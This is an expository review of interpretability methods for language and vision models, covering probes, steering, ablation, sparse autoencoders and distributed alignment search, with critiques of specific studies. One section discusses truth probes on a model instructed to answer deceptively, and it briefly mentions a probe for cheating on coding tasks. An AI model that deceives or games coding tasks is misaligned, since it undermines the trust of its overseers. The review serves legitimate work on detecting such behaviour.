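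Training also affects whether a probe can read the decision. Without written reasoning, the original Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so there was hardly any selective decision for a probe to detect. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to answer directly, and a probe at the same position in the prompt reached an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for predictions from the text. So the decision can be read at this position, but the original model apparently hadn't computed it there.

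Random word sampling can also delay a decision, because the model may reason differently each time it receives the same prompt. If the model would call a tool in 60% of runs, no probe reading only the prompt can predict the outcome correctly more than 60% of the time on average.

The late AUC may have a simpler explanation. By the end of the reasoning, the model may have written its conclusion, and the probe may be reading that text. Emission-controlled probing, described above, addresses a similar problem.

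Mendi and Bent also edited the reasoning. Cutting it short changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the decisions closer to the original ones than filler alone did. The content of the reasoning therefore had some influence, although much of the change came from disrupting its usual form. They did not steer the model, so we don't know whether the direction the late probe reads affects the decision.

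### Choosing between tools

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* covers the next decision, which tool to call. For each of 15 tools, the researchers averaged the activations at the last prompt token over a few requests that needed that tool. To switch a call from one tool to another, they subtracted the first tool's average from the second's and added 0.7 times the difference to the activations at the last layer.

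Across eight models, steering with a vector switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of 210 held-out pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs, and random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs.

The best scores were close to the maximum that the test allowed. Steering the last layer at this position can change only the next token, and four of the tools had names that began with "get". Steering therefore couldn't switch a request from one of these four tools to another, and it could switch requests for the remaining tools to only one of the four. That left 165 pairs, or 79% of the total, that steering could switch, and it switched 161 to 163 of them in the three strongest models.

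The same limit appeared with 15 real programming interfaces from five fields, including finance. Steering moved the call to the right field in 87% to 100% of pairs but to the right interface in only 23% to 37%, even though the researchers had also used the test requests to build the vectors.

Steering the last layer might only raise the score of a tool's name. To test this, the researchers compared their direction, a difference of averages, with one built from the output weights for the tools' names. The output-weight direction worked at least as well at the last layer, but the difference of averages switched more calls in the middle layers of the three models they examined.

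They then removed the part of the difference of averages that lay along the tools' output directions. At the best middle layers, 92% to 100% of the switches remained, while at the last layer at most two of the 210 pairs switched. The direction therefore influences the choice before the model starts converting that choice into a tool's name.

The researchers also compared the averages with a trained linear discriminant, but only for reading which tool a request needed. One method picked the tool whose average was closest to the request's activations, and the other used the discriminant. The table gives their accuracy on BFCL and on MetaTool, where the ten available tools are similar:

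| Model | BFCL, averages | BFCL, discriminant | MetaTool, averages | MetaTool, discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 59% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 56% | 58% | 43% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 53% | 77% | 79% |

The discriminant did better on MetaTool in all three models, perhaps because it could cancel variation shared by the similar tools. On BFCL, it had few examples to learn from and gave no consistent advantage. A small text encoder given only the MetaTool requests scored 75% using averages, better than two of the three models. Much of what these methods read may therefore be the topic of the request and not the model's choice.

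### Needing a tool and calling one

Whether a question requires a tool depends on the model. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary if a model failed a question at least once in ten attempts without it. By this definition, four models made the wrong decision about calling a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones.

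Cheng and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both probes often worked on held-out questions, but in late layers at the last prompt token, their weights were nearly perpendicular. They conclude that the models often represent the need for a tool but fail to call one.

A classifier's weights depend partly on the noise it cancels, so perpendicular weights are not good evidence that the signals for need and action are unrelated. In the earlier two-neuron example, the difference of means for the choice was (2, 0). Suppose a second variable has a difference of (2, 2), with the same noise. The cosine similarity is 0.71 between these differences but 0.03 between the discriminant weights. Comparing differences of means would better show how much the signals for need and action overlap.

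The probe for need is still useful. Using it to force or block tool calls reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong decisions from 41.6% to 9.4% on held-out arithmetic questions and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. But difficult arithmetic questions often look different from easy ones, so the probe may be detecting difficulty from the form of the question. The improvement also doesn't show that the model normally uses the signal, because the probe controlled the calls directly.

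### Turning choices between tasks into utilities

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks and had them choose which one to complete. From these choices, they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to prefer. They used Thurstonian utilities, which treat a task's appeal as varying randomly around its average. In the usual form of this model, the probability of choosing task A over task B is

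P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is a task's utility, σ is how much its appeal varies, and Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. If A's utility exceeds B's by the square root in the formula, the model should choose A 84% of the time. The fitting procedure searches for the utilities that make the observed choices most likely. The difference μ_A − μ_B serves as the decision variable, while each utility is an input to the choice, like the offer values in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex.

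The researchers trained a linear probe with an L2 penalty to predict the utilities from activations at the token that ends the user's message. They used 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 to choose the penalty and another 1,000 for testing. The correlation between predicted and measured utilities was 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of training, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. Both probes also did better than one trained on a separate text encoder.

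A probe could do well here by detecting that a task is harmful, since the models usually avoid such tasks. To separate harmfulness from preference, the researchers told Gemma to adopt an evil persona. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than benign ones under the default persona, but 1.15 points higher under the evil one. The text-encoder probe still scored harmful tasks lower under the evil persona, though the gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01.

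The direction transfers only partly between personas. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the default ones. When the researchers applied the default probe to the evil persona's activations, its predictions correlated at +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities. The predictions therefore don't just reproduce the default preferences, but they account for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. When the researchers made Qwen sadistic by fine-tuning instead of prompting, almost nothing transferred either way.

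The probe also gave different scores to true and false statements. Under the Gaussian formulas above, the reported separations correspond to AUCs of about 0.91 in Gemma and 0.82 in Qwen. The models may represent true statements as better than false ones, or the direction may partly track truth itself.

### Steering preferences

Gilg and colleagues used the trained probe's weights as the steering direction, rather than a difference of means. They added this direction to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. In Gemma, a push of 6% of the average activation length towards one task raised the probability of choosing it to about 99%, and the same push in the opposite direction lowered it to about 1%. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

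These results came from 150 pairs of tasks, some with one harmful task and one benign one. The researchers chose the layer using a mostly separate set of pairs, but they chose which range of steering strengths to show after seeing the results. Across six personas, steering over the same range moved the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95% on average.

Changing the activations for only one task had a smaller effect. When both tasks were benign, lowering one task's score could reliably make Gemma choose the other, but raising it made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose that task. The researchers suggest that the model already values most ordinary tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise their scores.

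None of their methods produced a comparable effect in Qwen, even though Qwen's utilities were easier to predict. Qwen sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, which may make steering a single layer less effective, but the cause isn't known. Even in Gemma, preferences on new cases were easiest to read at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23. Probes for truth, covered below, also show that the best direction for prediction may not be the best for control.

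Gilg and colleagues also found several perpendicular directions that predicted preferences on ordinary tasks. Their results therefore show that Gemma has a direction that researchers can use to read and change its preferences, but not that it has only one such direction.

### Pain and pleasure as consequences of a choice

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) studied a game in which Gemma-2-9B chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise points. Some versions add that choosing 3 causes pain, and others that choosing 2 causes pleasure, with the intensity given as a number from 1 to 10 or one of eight descriptions, such as "mild". The model normally chose 3, but it almost never did when 3 came with pain, and it often chose 2 when 2 came with pleasure.

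The researchers trained probes to distinguish pain prompts from pleasure prompts using activations at the last token. The AUC was 1.00 from the first or second layer, depending on which part of the layer they read.

This perfect score is almost no evidence about the choice, because the researchers tested the probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to. With only 36 different prompts, overfitting alone could probably have produced it. The researchers therefore do not claim that the probes would work on new prompts.

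The pain and pleasure prompts also differ in wording. All the pain prompts contain the word "pain", all the pleasure prompts contain "pleasure", and the two kinds attach the feeling to different numbers. A baseline that counted only words and word pairs recovered much of the distinction. The probes may therefore have detected the wording rather than anything the model uses to choose between options.

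To test for a causal effect, the researchers subtracted the average activation for pain from the average for pleasure. They added this direction at different places in the first 16 of the model's 42 layers and measured the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3". Steering changed this margin in the later of these layers, most strongly in the attention output of layer 14. Patching and ablation suggested that several attention heads contributed and none was solely responsible.

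They also steered along the difference between the output weights for "2" and "3". Adding that direction just before the output must raise the margin, whatever the model represents about pain or pleasure. This test therefore checks that the experiment is working but provides no evidence about valence, meaning how good or bad something is.

The valence direction is also poorly suited to finding what changes the choice. Pain on option 3 and pleasure on option 2 both favour 2 over 3. If each raised the margin by 5 along the same direction, subtracting one average from the other would cancel that effect. The resulting direction would distinguish pain from pleasure but miss the shared signal that changes the choice. Comparing each condition with prompts that mention no feeling would preserve this signal.

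These results support the limited conclusions that descriptions of pain and pleasure affect the model's choices and that its activations differ between the two kinds of prompt. They are only weak evidence that a general valence signal connects the description to the choice, and they don't test whether the model feels anything. A stronger experiment would attach pain and pleasure to each option equally often, then test whether steering towards pain moves the model away from whichever option the feeling is attached to.

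## When do probe accuracy and causal effect come apart in artificial networks?

A probe can accurately read a variable from activations that have no effect on a network's output. Replacing activations can also change the output even when probes read little from them. Interventions can be misleading whether or not they change the output.

### Removing what a probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran the first systematic test of the gap between probe accuracy and causal effect in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed a property, such as each word's part of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much its word predictions changed. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much the model depended on that property.

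Deleting a probe's direction once usually doesn't remove a property completely. In the earlier two-neuron example, the discriminant predicted the choice with 92% accuracy. After its direction is removed from the activations, a new probe still reaches 59%. Amnesic probing therefore repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction until linear probes fail. In the example, removing the difference-of-means direction instead would reduce accuracy to 50% in one step, because it makes the average activations for the two choices equal.

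A property the network uses can look unused if its removal is incomplete and the network still has access to it, while an unused property can look important if the removal also takes out other information.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a probe's direction affect the model's answer. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively about factual statements and recorded its activations just before it wrote "True" or "False". A single direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

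They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. If w is the probe's direction, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is that feature's activation, the probe's score is approximately

wᵀh ≈ Σ fᵢ(wᵀdᵢ)

The researchers ranked the features by alignment with the probe, which is the size of wᵀdᵢ. They also ranked the features by how much a small change in fᵢ would change the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

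Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%) when the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half.

Ablation can also change answers by breaking the model. The researchers tested for coherence by checking that the model still answered "True" or "False", which it always did. This is a weak check, because a model that answered "False" to everything would also pass. In one test of 800 statements, ablation changed 86 of the 710 "True" answers (12%) and 4 of the 90 "False" answers (4%). The features therefore push the answer towards "True", and removing them did not make the model more accurate.

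The researchers also compared several ways of choosing 16 features to remove:

| How the features were chosen | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and activation combined | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Sensitivity of the output | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ranking by alignment did badly because it ignores each feature's activation, fᵢ. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. To account for both, the researchers trained a mask to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible. Only three of the 16 features ranked highest by the mask were among the 16 most aligned. Ranking by sensitivity has a similar weakness, because the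 effect of a tiny change to a feature does not reliably predict the effect of removing it.

Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, about as many as removing the mask's 16 features. The direction was therefore readable and causally relevant, but the important features could not be identified from the weights alone. Logistic regression would have given an even less stable selection of features. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% under different penalties, but the overlap between its top 30 features and those of the unpenalised version fell as low as 0.07.

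These results come from one layer of one model. The method did not transfer to a probe for cheating on coding tasks in Qwen3-8B, where the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Removing the selected features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the autoencoder's reconstruction but almost none on the real activations. A null result from such features is weak evidence about the probe or the model.

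### Readable in one place, used in another

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between probe accuracy and causal effect in both directions within a single 12-layer vision transformer that counts squares and rectangles. The network divides an image into patches and gives each patch a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the whole image, and the network computes its answer from that token.

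In one experiment, the first image contained objects A and B, and the second contained only A. The researchers copied the activation at A's position in the two-object run to the same position in the one-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the network's count from one to two, even though A was in both images.

Linear probes could not read the count accurately from these middle-layer object tokens. Probe accuracy rose above 90% in the final layers, but by then patching the object tokens had no effect. Probes could read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

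Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still moving information from the object tokens to the CLS token in the middle layers. Changing the CLS token at that stage may have little effect because later layers keep updating it. After the transfer, the object tokens still contain the count, but later layers no longer read it from them.

The middle-layer result arises partly because the patch needs less precise information than the probe. To change the answer from one to two, a patch only has to shift the balance between those two options, while the probe had to choose among ten counts. In another test, the researchers moved one object's activation from a four-object image to a one-object image. The count rose to two but never to four, so the activation seems to carry a rough signal rather than the exact total. The probes also had only 750 training images for 768 activations per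 token, and more data might have helped them decode the signal.

### A perfect score that locates nothing

A probe can also be too accurate to be useful. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on images use visual representations to solve puzzles written only in text. In Chameleon-7B, they computed a direction by subtracting the average image-token embedding from the average text-token embedding. Removing this direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logic puzzles by 5.6 points.

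They then trained probes to distinguish navigation prompts from logic prompts. A probe with access to all 4,096 activations scored 1.000 at each of the 32 layers. The two kinds of prompt use different words, so this probe could succeed at any layer, and its scores couldn't be used to predict where the ablation would work.

A probe that read only the projection onto the chosen direction was more informative. Its accuracy averaged 0.944 in layers 0 to 6, 0.982 in layers 7 to 15 and 0.683 in later layers. These scores narrowed the search to the first half of the network but did not single out layer 5, where the probe scored 1.000. The evidence for even this narrowing is weak, because the average scores in these regions were at most about 1.5 standard deviations above those of random directions.

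In Qwen3-VL-8B, the corresponding direction distinguished the prompts with only 54.0% accuracy at layer 8, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. Yet removing it damaged performance on a task about coloured objects more than removing any of 100 random directions did. In the image-understanding pathway of the BAGEL model, by contrast, the direction distinguished the prompts with 72.9% accuracy, well above random directions, but removing it did not selectively harm spatial reasoning.

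The Qwen comparison is less striking than it looks from these numbers. The probe predicted the type of puzzle, and a direction can carry information needed for a spatial task without distinguishing that task from others. Removing the direction also hardly affected navigation, one of the two tasks the probe compared.

In a closer test, the researchers used only navigation puzzles and trained probes to predict whether the route ended ahead of or behind its starting point. Across ten models, probes on all the activations were 82.5% to 90.4% accurate, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. The directions that mattered under ablation predicted this position poorly. In eight of the models, though, the full probe was most accurate at the earliest layer, so it may have relied partly on simple cues in the instructions.

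### Correct information behind a wrong answer

If a probe can read the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one, the information was available but did not determine the output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models two labelled values separated by filler text and asked for one of them. When Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong value, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

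Speech models show a similar gap. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) asked five models to name the emotion in a recording. The models were right 47.4% of the time on average, compared with 75.2% for probes on the activations at the same token. Part of the gap came from the models' bias towards particular answers, and correcting the logits for this bias improved accuracy in every test.

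To find out whether the remaining information affected the answer, the researchers paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions. They then swapped activations between the model's runs on the two recordings, but only along directions that were informative for a probe and lay outside the span of the output weights for the answer options. These swaps usually had little more effect than swapping a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

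This is why a probe for a decision variable needs the agent's own choices as labels, not the correct answers.

### Fitting a subspace by its causal effect

Distributed alignment search uses interventions to find a subspace in the first place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as a form of patching along a new set of axes. It works as follows:

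1. Write down a causal model, a simple hypothesis about which variables the network computes and how they determine its answer.
2. Choose a layer and token, and rotate the activation vector h with a matrix R.
3. Assign a block of the rotated coordinates to each variable and leave the rest for everything else.
4. Run the network on a base input and a source input. Replace one block in the base run with the same block from the source run, rotate back, and let the base run continue.
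5. Work out what the causal model would answer if that variable had its source value and the other variables kept their base values.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent until the network's answers match those predictions as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

For one variable, the swap is

h* = R⁻¹[(I − P)Rh_base + PRh_source]

where P keeps the coordinates in the chosen block and sets the others to zero. The researchers then test the fitted rotation on new pairs of inputs. The share of swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the causal model.

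The basic method requires researchers to try different block sizes by hand. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size along with the rotation.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, applied the method to questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Their causal model had two variables, the difference between the logarithms of the numbers and the difference between the logarithms of the unit sizes. The decision variable is the sum of the two. In this example, they are about +1.96 and −2, so the sum is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger.

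Each test inserted the number difference from one source question and the unit difference from another into a third question. The causal model predicts that the network will choose the first quantity if their sum is positive. At the last token of the second unit, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 87.6% to 95.5% of cases, depending on the layer and the training run, compared with 50% by chance. Three rival causal models, including one that converted both quantities to a common scale, scored lower but still above chance.

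A high score doesn't prove that the causal model is right in detail. Sasaki and colleagues also tried to predict the language model's preferences directly. For quantities of nearly equal size, knowing only which number and which unit were larger explained 76% of the variation, while the exact differences explained 6%. So the network may use cruder cues than the causal model assumes and may still agree with it on most questions. The researchers say that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism.

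In one of the original experiments, a subspace perfectly matched a variable for whether one word implies another, as "puppy" implies "dog". But the subspace could be divided into parts that represented the identities of the words. A swap can therefore succeed by transferring the inputs to a decision, which the network computes later. A subspace for whether two items were equal could not be divided in this way.

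### Can a fitted subspace create its own pathway?

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues raised the more serious objection that intervening on a fitted subspace may change the answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

Suppose the activation along direction A is −1 when an agent goes left and +1 when it goes right, but no later stage uses it. The activation along direction B is always zero in normal runs, but a positive value would make the agent go right. Patching either direction alone has no effect, because A is unused and patching B replaces zero with zero.

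Suppose we now patch along the diagonal between A and B, from a run where the agent goes right into one where it goes left. The two runs differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the left run's activations, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). B is now positive, so the agent goes right. A probe could also read the choice from the diagonal, because the diagonal has a component along A. The diagonal therefore looks both decodable and causal, although the agent's normal choice depends on neither A nor B.

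Testing on new pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the same patch works on all of them. Makelov and colleagues argue that weakly active directions like B are likely to exist when there are many dimensions, and that the illusion extends to larger subspaces.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, show that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion so broadly that some intuitive and desirable explanations qualify. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

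The replies weaken the objection, but the two-direction example still shows that a successful patch is not enough by itself. Researchers can look for the problem by patching parts of the fitted subspace separately and checking whether the patched activations stay within their normal range. In the example they do not, because B takes the value 1, which never happens when the agent runs normally.

### Misleading successes and misleading failures

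Steering can also take activations outside their normal range. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used one direction per layer to switch a model's output between languages. At the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering produced almost entirely Chinese characters, but the text tended to become repetitive. Counting Chinese characters alone would have made this layer look like one of the best for control.

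A null result can be equally misleading. When Srivastav removed the language direction from Qwen's early or middle layers, replies to Chinese prompts stayed about 89% Chinese. Removing it at the last layer reduced the share to 17.6%. The earlier removals may have had little effect because later layers can rebuild the signal from other information, much as other neurons seem to compensate when researchers silence part of a monkey's cortex.

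Zhang and colleagues looked for a backup pathway in BAGEL. After removing the direction that supported spatial reasoning, they amplified a subspace from the model's other visual pathway. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points on spatial tasks but also by 5.1 on control tasks, so this is only weak evidence of a backup for spatial information. If researchers suspect two copies of a signal, removing both together is a better test than removing each separately.

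A null result can also come from estimating the wrong direction. In Chameleon-30B, Zhang and colleagues first estimated the difference between text and images without passing real images through the model. Removing the resulting directions had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They then re-estimated the direction from the model's activations on real images. Removing the new direction in the middle layers lowered navigation accuracy by 33.6 points but logic accuracy by only 0.4.

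### What a random control has to match

In steering experiments, such as those on tool calling, adding a random vector of the same length tests whether any equally large change to the activations would have the same effect. Srivastav found that steering at layer 18 of Qwen made the output 99.4% Chinese, compared with 2.7% for the random vectors. In the late layers of a small Llama model, random vectors also changed the language somewhat, so successful steering there is weaker evidence.

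A random direction of the same length is a weak control for ablation. It typically accounts for only about 1/4,096 of the squared length of a 4,096-dimensional vector, so removing it hardly disturbs the network. Zhang and colleagues therefore scaled their random ablations to remove as much from each activation vector as the real one. In Chameleon-7B's early layers, the real ablation harmed navigation 15.2 points more than logic. For 20 matched random ablations, this difference averaged −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6.

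The same problem affects sets of features. Tiwari and colleagues removed equal numbers of chosen and random features, but the random ones were a weak baseline because removing them barely changed the model's output probabilities. The features most aligned with the probe were a better comparison. Removing them changed fewer answers than removing the features high on both lists, even though it took away more of the activation vector's length (13.9% compared with 5.7%).

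A matched control can also undercut an apparent causal effect. Zhang and colleagues removed the direction at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B and added it back at layer 6, which restored 8.0 of the 13.2 points of navigation accuracy lost in that experiment. But random directions of the same length restored 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the recovery isn't evidence that the network needed that particular direction back.

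Random subspaces are too weak a control for distributed alignment search, because a subspace fitted to change the answer should beat random ones even if it works through an unnatural pathway. Sasaki and colleagues used a stricter control by fitting subspaces for rival causal models with the same training method and nearly the same total number of dimensions.
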